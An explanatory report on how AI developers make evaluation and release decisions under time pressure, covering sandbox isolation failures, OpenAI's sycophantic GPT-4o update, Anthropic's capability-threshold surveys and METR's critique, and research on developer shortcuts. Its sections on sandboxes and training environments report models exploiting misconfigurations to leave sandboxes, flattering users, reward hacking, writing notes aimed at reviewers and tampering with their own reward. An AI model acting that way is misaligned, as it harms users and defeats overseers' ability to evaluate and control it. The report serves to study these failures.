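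- **Verify isolation before every evaluation.** By default the environment should connect only to the model's own programming interface. Before the tests begin, the partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- **Confirm that the task is solvable.** Agents that can't reach their target often look for another way to finish, which may lead them out of bounds.
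- **State what is in and out of scope.** The prompt should name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- **Write limits as instructions.** The prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- **Monitor during the run.** The monitor should know the scope, alert a person to any violation and end the exercise.

Having the model attack its own sandbox improves on a simple connection test because the model will try indirect routes that a tester may not think of. Anthropic, like its partners, needs to check its sandboxes. When it reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

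AISI reports that it also gave a model an unsolvable task, after accidentally misconfiguring a cybersecurity test. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. Checking beforehand that a task is solvable would not have caught every problem in Anthropic's case, though. The research model's target was working when the run began and shut down a day later, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target. A working way to give up would have helped in both instances.

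The rule about wording is the easiest to adopt. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, a model that finds a connection has a reason to conclude that the connection is fake. "You should not access the internet" stays valid whatever the network's configuration. It also gives a monitor a clear rule to enforce, whereas a model that was only told it had no access breaks no rule by using an unexpected connection.

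An instruction still cannot replace a sealed network, because Mythos 5 usually disregarded its reminder after three turns. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. It has not published evidence on how well partners follow the new rules or how many misconfigurations they have caught.

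## Release decisions that rest on the available metrics

Anthropic used Irregular's hacking exercises partly to decide how to release its models. A release decision is also a safety decision, and an unusually consequential one, because it can give hundreds of millions of people access to a model. Developers need to know whether the model will harm those people or help them harm others, and they judge this from benchmark scores, ratings from a small group of users and the opinions of their staff.

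### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, collects examples from users, though these can't show how often this happened. In one, a user mentioned having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

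By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. The company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks, such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good |
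| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No measure of sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few users who get the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems. But none of this work had produced a test for sycophancy before release. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

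OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a vague complaint from its testers. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI had assessed whether people liked the model instead of the harder question of whether it was good for them.

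OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline. Georgetown Law considers the release premature and points to earlier departures of safety staff and cuts in testing, but their link to this decision is an inference.

### User approval as a reward and as evidence

OpenAI used approval in two ways that failed differently, the first of which was in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

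This was an early assessment. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI also used user feedback as evidence for the release. An A/B test gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI's tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they measured much the same thing the model had just been trained to increase.

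Suppose that in 5% of conversations an honest answer would disappoint the user, and that 40% of users in those conversations approve of an honest answer while 90% approve of a flattering one. (The numbers are invented.) If training makes the model flatter all of these users and changes nothing else, overall approval rises by 2.5 percentage points. The A/B test would correctly show that users prefer the new model, but the entire gain would come from flattering users instead of answering honestly. A larger test would measure the gain more precisely but would not reveal its cause.

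Goodhart's law explains the training part of this problem, where approval became less informative because training optimized for it. But even without that reward, an A/B test would be poor at detecting sycophancy, because users like sycophantic answers. Such tests are much better at finding faults that annoy people, such as slow answers or broken code.

A developer needs a measure other than users' immediate approval to catch a fault that users enjoy. For example, a tester can ask a model the same factual question twice, with the user favouring the right answer the first time and the wrong answer the second, and check whether the model's answer changes. Georgetown Law lists public datasets for testing sycophancy. It also cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict people's preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. The danger of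 rewarding approval was therefore publicly known two years before the launch.

### Ruling out a capability after the benchmarks saturate

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Developers have many tests for dangerous capabilities, but the best models now pass most of them. Anthropic's documents from 2026 show how one company has dealt with this.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards or a more detailed justification for a model that crosses one of its capability thresholds. In early 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. The company worries that AI that can do its own research could speed up AI progress until people can no longer assess the risks in time.

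Anthropic tested for this with tasks that such a researcher should be able to do. A model that fails them probably lacks the ability, so failure helps rule out that it has reached the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that it has, because the tasks are short and well defined, while the job involves weeks of ambiguous work. Once a model passes, Anthropic has to find other evidence.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks before its release in February 2026. In one task, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental supporting software. Anthropic concluded in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey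 of 16 technical staff.

The survey asked whether three months of work on the model's tools would probably enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already", some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, and rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

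METR, which had access to the survey questions, found several faults in this evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes these criticisms:

- The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.
- The survey's opening told staff that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
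- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk.
- One of those five never directly answered that the model was below the threshold, so the claim that no participant thought it met the threshold was inaccurate.
- AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

The first point may be the most serious, because if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and their unanimous answer would have concealed a large risk. The selective follow-up could also have hidden risk, since questioning only the five who gave alarming answers could hardly increase the number of such answers. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question.

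METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. But METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, and this evidence had only appeared since the release, so Anthropic could not have used it in February. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication, though it didn't redact anything.

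Anthropic limited how much depended on the survey, so a wrong answer from it would have made less difference than the criticism might suggest. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the company would have needed a certain level of security and a written argument that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. It already applied that level of security, and it prepared a report on sabotage risks anyway, partly to avoid relying on such a subjective assessment.

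Anthropic used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results, though it did not give time pressure as a reason for choosing a survey. It judged the risk small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But it warned that when schedules are tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The model can then influence the results used to evaluate it.

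### From surveys to judgement

In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 people about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't ask people to clarify their answers this time, though it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers.

By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. To reach it, a model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey still asked about entry-level staff, and its results were only supporting evidence. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold mainly because its staff used the model every day and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The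 company described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, and admitted that its basis was hard to make clear to outsiders.

Anthropic published some examples to support the judgement. In one, the model finished optimising a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Examples like this show that a model has weaknesses, but people chose them for that purpose, so they can't show how often it works well.

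In September Anthropic stopped running the old tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on daily use, the trend in benchmark scores, internal measures of research speed, and a newer test called CoBench. In CoBench, a model gets Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they were on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. The best score in August was 62.8%, from an unreleased model, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

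CoBench resembles real research work more than the old tasks do, and models still have room to improve on it. But it covers only one part of the job, and Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Opus 5, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The 85% mark is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody can check it until a model comes close. Anthropic rated the risk "low" but said it was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

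METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model did worse than experts on the tasks that required the most judgement. METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they put at about fourfold. So staff errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

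Measuring output instead of opinion doesn't solve the problem. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human staff work. But Anthropic argues that doubling each researcher's productivity would not double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on things like computing power and extra effort brings diminishing returns. A large output figure alone therefore can't show that a model has crossed such a threshold.

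### When the threshold changes

A developer can also change the threshold that the evidence is judged against. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to any model that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. The new wording requires a model to be able to "functionally substitute" for experts who are hard to find, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is hard to distinguish from the old wording.

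Rewording a threshold when models are close to it looks like an attempt to avoid it, whatever the motive. There can still be good reasons for the change. The old phrase was vague, and a developer learns more about a danger by studying it. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than it gave weaker models, without declaring that they had crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz accepts the new wording for automated research but worries that the biology threshold now covers only one route to harm. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but would prefer them to honour it even then, because companies rushing to release will be tempted to rationalise. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

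### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time for safety testing. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester calling the change "reckless". The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), who said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and attributes the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. All three articles repeat the same Financial Times story, so they don't corroborate one another.

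OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations. That could well be true for tests that a computer can run and score, but it is less convincing for expert testing, where people need time to notice problems nobody told them to look for.

The story appeared about two weeks before the GPT-4o update, but it was about tests for serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons. It is not evidence that OpenAI shortened checks for sycophancy, and no such checks existed.

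Two later system cards give some testing periods but don't compare them with earlier ones, so they don't show a trend. A US government centre had one week to test whether Opus 4.6 could help with biological weapons, and METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Some people inside the industry do think it is moving too fast. Kahn reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

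### What to do with an expert's unease

OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update is easier to defend than its outcome suggests. Some testers were uneasy but couldn't identify a specific danger, and every other signal was good. Experienced testers may find something odd about almost any new model. A company that held back every model its testers felt uneasy about would rarely release anything, including updates that fix real problems. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how informative the warning was.

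This is a good argument against giving every tester a veto, but OpenAI had other options besides launching and cancelling. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them most, then tested whether the model behaved the same way in other conversations. A week's delay would have done users little harm because the previous version still worked, while the launch exposed them all to the fault at once. Under the expected-cost rule for a safety gate, even a fairly small chance that the testers were right would have justified the extra week.

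Anthropic's threshold decisions also rely on experts, but there the experts' opinion allows a release to go ahead. An opinion in favor of release needs stronger support than an objection, for much the same reason that a tool's "read-only" label deserves less trust than its "destructive" label. A tester who objects to a launch has little to gain by inventing a problem, whereas staff who find a model safe enough work for the company that wants to sell it. They may be honest and still resolve doubts in their employer's favor. Outside reviewers such as METR can provide some of the missing support if they see the evidence before the release.

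After the rollback, OpenAI promised that issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could block a launch on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

Public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept its main promise. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. In August 2026 Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, thought that both OpenAI and Anthropic had so far made what seemed like good decisions about what to release and when, given what was known at the time. But he was judging their decisions in general, and he didn't identify a launch that OpenAI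 stopped because testers were uneasy.

Outsiders would have trouble spotting such a case, because a company has little reason to announce that it held back an update nobody was expecting. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing, with each release, the objections its testers raised and what it did about them. Over several releases, this would also show how often testers' vague unease turns out to be right.

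## Why deadlines favour the signal at hand

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o release does not mention a deadline, and the same is true of most of the incidents described so far. Anthropic's hurried July diagnosis of the break-ins is the clearest exception. The case for blaming deadlines therefore rests mostly on research into how people and organisations work. The argument has four steps:

1. Finding out whether something is safe takes time and effort.
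2. An easier answer is already available.
3. A deadline raises the price of looking further.
4. Nothing happens straight away to punish someone who accepts the easier answer.

Time pressure comes in only at the third step. If the other three steps are enough to make engineers substitute a proxy for a safety judgment, removing the deadline will not prevent it.

### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002) described attribute substitution, in which people judge one property in place of another. They argued that this happens when the property people care about is hard to assess, a related one comes readily to mind, and they don't correct the swap by thinking more carefully. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of the Princeton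 students asked for the ball's price said 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The students saw no need to check an answer that felt right. Checking takes a few seconds, so shortage of time can't be the main reason for the mistake.

Haste can make substitution more likely. People tend to think a technology they like is both useful and safe, although useful things are often dangerous. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger in students who had to answer quickly. The students seem to have relied on how much they liked a technology instead of judging its risk.

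Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, is a related habit that is often deliberate. A person who satisfices stops looking through the options once one is good enough. For example, an engineer might use a declared age to set the reading level of an explanation, knowing that some users lie and knowing when the declaration would no longer be good enough. If the engineer comes to believe that the declaration establishes the user's age, that is substitution, and the engineer no longer has a reason to ask when the declaration would be inadequate.

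An easy signal can be a good one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a critic of Kahneman's work, has shown with colleagues that a rule based on one good cue can match or beat more complex calculations. Whether engineers should stop at the first signal depends on how long another check would take and what losses it would prevent.

In an invented example, a check takes two days and has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would do users harm equivalent to 500 lost working days. On average the check saves ten days for two days' work, so it is worth doing. If a deadline makes each day of delay four times as harmful, the two days count as eight, and the check is still worth doing.

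But the team may not bear the whole loss. If it bears a tenth, the check saves the team only one day, and a team that considers only its own interests will skip the check even without a deadline. If it bears nine-tenths, it will do the check despite the deadline. In this example, the deadline changes the decision only when the team bears between a fifth and four-fifths of the loss. For many safety gates, the team's share is probably smaller, because the harm falls on patients, other drivers or users' children.

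### Programmers who stored passwords as plain text

A series of experiments on password storage tests what happens when a programmer can easily see whether a program works but not whether it is secure. A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Before hashing, the website should add a random value, called a salt, to each password so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

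In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Half of each group used a framework with built-in functions for secure storage, and the rest had to write their own.

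*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Some of those who had stored passwords insecurely said they would have taken more care for a real company. So for *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019), the researchers posed as a start-up for sharing sports photos and hired 43 freelancers to finish its registration code. They excluded one freelancer who suspected it was a study from the main comparison.

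| | Students | Freelancers (first submission) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 8 hours | None |
| Average time taken | 5.1 hours | About 3 days |
| Secure when not asked for security | 0 of 20 | 4 of 21 |
| Secure when asked | 12 of 20 | 13 of 21 |

Any use of a hash function counted as secure, but no student met even this low standard without being asked to. Most students had time to spare, and the freelancers could take as long as they liked, so a deadline can't explain the results. One freelancer still gave lack of time as a reason, perhaps because of other work.

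Asking helped partly because many of the freelancers already knew roughly what to do. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage, and 12 of the 18 who got this request then added a hash. The median response time was a little over three hours. One freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and finished it in ten minutes, though with an outdated method and no salt, while another asked for an extra €20.

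Some freelancers also replaced the question of whether a thief could recover the password with an easier one, whether a person could read it at a glance. Eight of them used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters. The result looks scrambled, but anyone can reverse it without a key. One freelancer explained that "the clear password is not visible".

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that 36 company developers produced significantly more secure solutions than the students, but that asking for security still made a significant difference. AI coding assistants have a similar weakness. According to *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), they consistently leave out critical protections when the prompt is basic, and explicit security guidance improves their code without making it reliably secure. The assistants don't face deadlines or career pressure, but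 they learned from code written by people who did.

### Reasons developers give

Surveys can reach developers in their ordinary jobs, where they face real deadlines. In *Think secure from the beginning*, Assal and Chiasson (2019) asked 123 developers in Canada and the United States about software security, including whether they agreed with 29 possible reasons for putting it off. Most developers disagreed with most of the reasons. The lack of a formal plan or process ranked first, followed by not knowing about tools for checking code. The third reason was that the team considered delivering features on time more important than dealing with security. Having no time ranked 18th.

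The gap between third and 18th place suggests that a deadline may matter more because it signals priorities than because it limits time. A developer with a free afternoon will probably spend it on the next feature if their manager asks only about the delivery date. Seven respondents who reported vulnerabilities in released software said that when a deadline approached, they shipped the product with a way to switch off the weak feature remotely if someone attacked it.

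The password experiments give a reason to be careful with these self-reports. Of 30 freelancers who said they stored passwords securely without being told to, 14 had just submitted an insecure first version. People who overestimate their own care may also underestimate how much hurrying affects them.

The survey also contains some evidence on the fourth step. Of the 43 respondents whose software had had a security problem, 79% said the problem had made them more concerned about security in the long term. Consequences seem to change behaviour when they reach the people responsible. But a programmer who stores passwords in plain text may have changed jobs by the time someone steals them.

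### Austin's model of shortcuts

Austin modelled the incentives in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). In the model, a shortcut is a flaw that a developer knowingly leaves in the software to meet a deadline and that the manager can't detect. An engineer who accepts a weak safety signal, knowing that it needs checking, can be taking such a shortcut.

Two developers work for the same manager. Each has a probability *p* of getting an impossible deadline, and neither knows about the other's. A developer with an impossible deadline must either report a delay or take a shortcut, and faces these penalties:

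- *C*, the damage to a developer's career from being late while the other appears to be on time.
- *Q*₁, the loss to each developer from poor software if one of them takes a shortcut.
- *Q*₂, the loss to each if both do.

The model assumes that *C* is the largest penalty and *Q*₁ the smallest. Suppose your colleague always reports delays honestly. If you report one too, you look bad only when your colleague had a realistic deadline, so your expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*C*. If you take a shortcut, you lose *Q*₁. Honesty is therefore at least as good when (1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *Q*₁, which means

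*p* ≥ 1 − *Q*₁/*C*.

In the model, a manager can eliminate shortcuts by making impossible deadlines so common that nearly everybody is late, because being late is then no embarrassment. Below that threshold, engineers take a shortcut for every impossible deadline, so making such deadlines slightly more common only makes the software worse.

Austin's prediction also assumes that, above the threshold, both developers will settle on honesty because it is better for both. The model allows another stable outcome there, in which both take shortcuts. If your colleague takes shortcuts, they always appear to be on time, so you always lose *C* by reporting a delay. You then do better by taking a shortcut yourself, whatever the value of *p*.

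*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental tests of the model. In one, 48 students chose between the two options over 48 rounds and earned money according to the penalties. In the other, 124 students did small web programming tasks over 11 rounds. The researchers set *Q*₁ at 2 points and *C* at 4, which puts the threshold at 50%.

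| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline | Shortcuts, as a share of impossible deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 57% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Students who faced impossible deadlines most of the time were more willing to admit a delay, as Austin had predicted, so more pressure may not always mean more shortcuts. But users of the software care about the total number of shortcuts, and the last column supports the model less well. In the programming experiment, the group with the most impossible deadlines took the most shortcuts overall, because their greater honesty did not make up for the larger number of temptations. The trend in honesty in that experiment was not statistically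 significant when the researchers compared pairs of students instead of counting every decision separately.

Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can help quality under the conditions they studied. The first experiment supports this better than the second. Neither experiment reproduced the fourth step of the argument about deadlines, because every shortcut lost the students points in the same round. At work, the loss from a poor safety check may come years later or fall on somebody else, so developers may treat *Q*₁ as close to zero. If *Q*₁ were 0.2 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 50% to 95%, so a manager who tried to produce honesty with impossible deadlines would need almost all of them to be impossible.

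### When hurrying does little damage

Some people work faster under pressure without doing noticeably worse work. Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, asked 54 students to review a software specification, such as one for a cash machine, and write test cases for it. Most did this twice, once with time pressure and once without. The researchers created the pressure by multiplying a student's score by a factor that fell from 1.8 for finishing in five minutes to 0.2 for taking 85 minutes.

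The hurried students found 5.9 defects per hour and the others 4.3. The hurried students found slightly fewer defects in total, 4.3 against 4.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The quality of the two groups' test cases was almost identical. With 97 observations, the experiment can't rule out a moderate drop in defects found. The researchers recommend time pressure only in moderation, for limited periods and on well-structured tasks.

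The students knew exactly what to look for and lost marks when they missed a defect. An engineer deciding whether a safety signal is good enough usually has no list of the ways it might fail and faces no immediate penalty for missing a problem.

In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) examined 5,414 sources and selected 102 relevant papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that productivity rose under time pressure and quality fell. The pressure usually came from errors in estimating project costs. They excluded papers that mentioned time pressure only afterwards, as a possible reason for an unexpected result, because they considered such remarks anecdotal. Reports on AI incidents deserve the same caution when someone cites a deadline as a cause only after the fact.

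Mäntylä and colleagues summarise studies from other fields that come closer to showing substitution. People in a hurry chose less demanding ways to solve maths problems, and negotiators relied more on stereotypes of the other side. But in an accounting experiment, time pressure reduced the harm done by irrelevant information. These mixed results may reflect what researchers call tunnelling, in which people short of time concentrate on the immediate goal and neglect the rest. This helps if the immediate goal is to find defects, but it is dangerous if the goal is to release a product and safety is among the things neglected.

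### How organisations drift

An organisation can come to depend on a weak signal gradually, without anyone making a bad decision in a hurry. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. All seven people on board died. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and the people responsible came to accept damage that the original design did not allow. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

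Safe returns were a convenient signal, and 24 of them must have seemed like a lot of evidence. But if a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, there is still about a 38% chance that 24 flights in a row will return safely. Anthropic's thousands of uneventful security tests were weak evidence of isolation for the same reason.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident documented pressure on NASA to launch more often. Vaughan argued that this pressure worked mainly by shaping what people at NASA considered normal, and that managers did not knowingly trade lives for the schedule. Critics think this excuses the managers too easily. The risk had not become normal to everyone. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching, and their managers overruled them.

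Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation has to stay away from bankruptcy, from a workload its staff can't bear, and from accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their work, and both pressures move the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. People get quick feedback about money and effort but almost none about how close they are to an accident. This account fits the four-step argument well, since a safety signal that takes little money or effort to obtain satisfies both the manager and the engineer. The theory's main weakness is that nobody can measure the distance to the boundary in advance. After an accident, anyone can claim the organisation had been drifting towards it, so the theory is hard to test.

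Erik Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2009), named for the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, concerns the small decisions that might lead to such drift. People rarely have time to be as thorough as they could be, so they rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that somebody else has already checked. The AI developers who accepted Irregular's description of its test environments were following much the same rule. Hollnagel stresses that these rules also make everyday work succeed, so finding that someone followed one before an accident does not identify the cause.

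The usual criticism of the principle is that it can explain any outcome, because people can attribute success to the right balance and failure to too little thoroughness. Safety and speed also don't always conflict. In Android, changes written in Rust, a safer language than C++, spent less time in review than C++ changes.

### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

In early 2026, Anthropic had a backlog of safety checks that resembles what these theories describe. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in training environments that set tasks and score the results. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task, and an environment that allows this teaches the model to cheat. Anthropic screens its environments with automated monitors, and people decide whether the flagged ones have a fault.

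By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than its staff could fix them. In February it had undone three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and had learned to pile on disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company also found that it had accidentally scored models on their written reasoning in some training runs, which might teach them to hide what they are thinking.

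In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying system and the review process, asked the environments' owners to test and repair them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

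The earlier process had failed to keep these environments out of production training. Anthropic has not published how serious the faults were or how much of the training used them, so the 10% figure does not show how much damage they did. To find out what such faults can do, the company trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Training entirely on flawed environments exaggerates the danger, but the result shows that false passes at this check can matter.

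Human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. The four steps offer a plausible explanation. It takes effort to establish whether a model can cheat in a complicated environment, and it is easy to assume the monitor is wrong again. A long queue leaves less time for each investigation, and a wrong dismissal causes the reviewer no immediate trouble.

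Anthropic doesn't explain the dismissals, however, and they may have had causes other than haste. The company wants to make the monitors more precise, which implies that they raise false alarms, and reviewers may have learned to expect them. If nine flags in ten were false, a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 90% of the time and miss every real problem. Anthropic documents the fast pace and the backlog but mentions no deadline, and the idea that either one caused the wrong dismissals is an inference.

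### Ignorance, incentives or no better signal

One way to distinguish time pressure from other reasons for relying on a weak signal is to ask what the builder would have done with another month. Time was the problem if the builder would have used it to find a better signal. The extra month would have changed little if the builder didn't know the signal was weak, had no reason to care, or couldn't have found a better one.

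Ignorance clearly explains some of the password results. Eight of the 20 students who were not asked for security did not know that hashing and salting were important. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They paid 159 people with Python skills, most of them professional developers, to build a small web application, and asked them all to pay attention to security. Those with more programming experience wrote significantly more secure code, while access to Google's AI model Gemini made no significant difference. The smaller studies of students and freelancers had found no clear effect of experience.

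Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because 12 freelancers who had first delivered plain text supplied a hash after a short request. Three of the 20 students said that getting the program working had seemed more important, and another three knew that security was necessary but gave no reason for leaving it out. Naiakshina and colleagues also found students who understood security well but didn't apply what they knew, and students who knew very little but wrote secure code. In the larger student study, everyone who submitted secure code had copied it from websites, so a good answer that was easy to find could make up for missing expertise.

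Incentives are harder to separate from deadlines, because a deadline is an incentive to value speed. In the freelance study, when the job offer asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. Once freelancers had taken the job, higher pay made no clear difference to whether their first version was secure. It was secure for 11 of the 22 who got the higher offer and 6 of the 20 who got the lower one, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. The developers in Assal and Chiasson's survey ranked financial rewards last among 21 reasons to care about security, although people may not like to admit that money motivates them.

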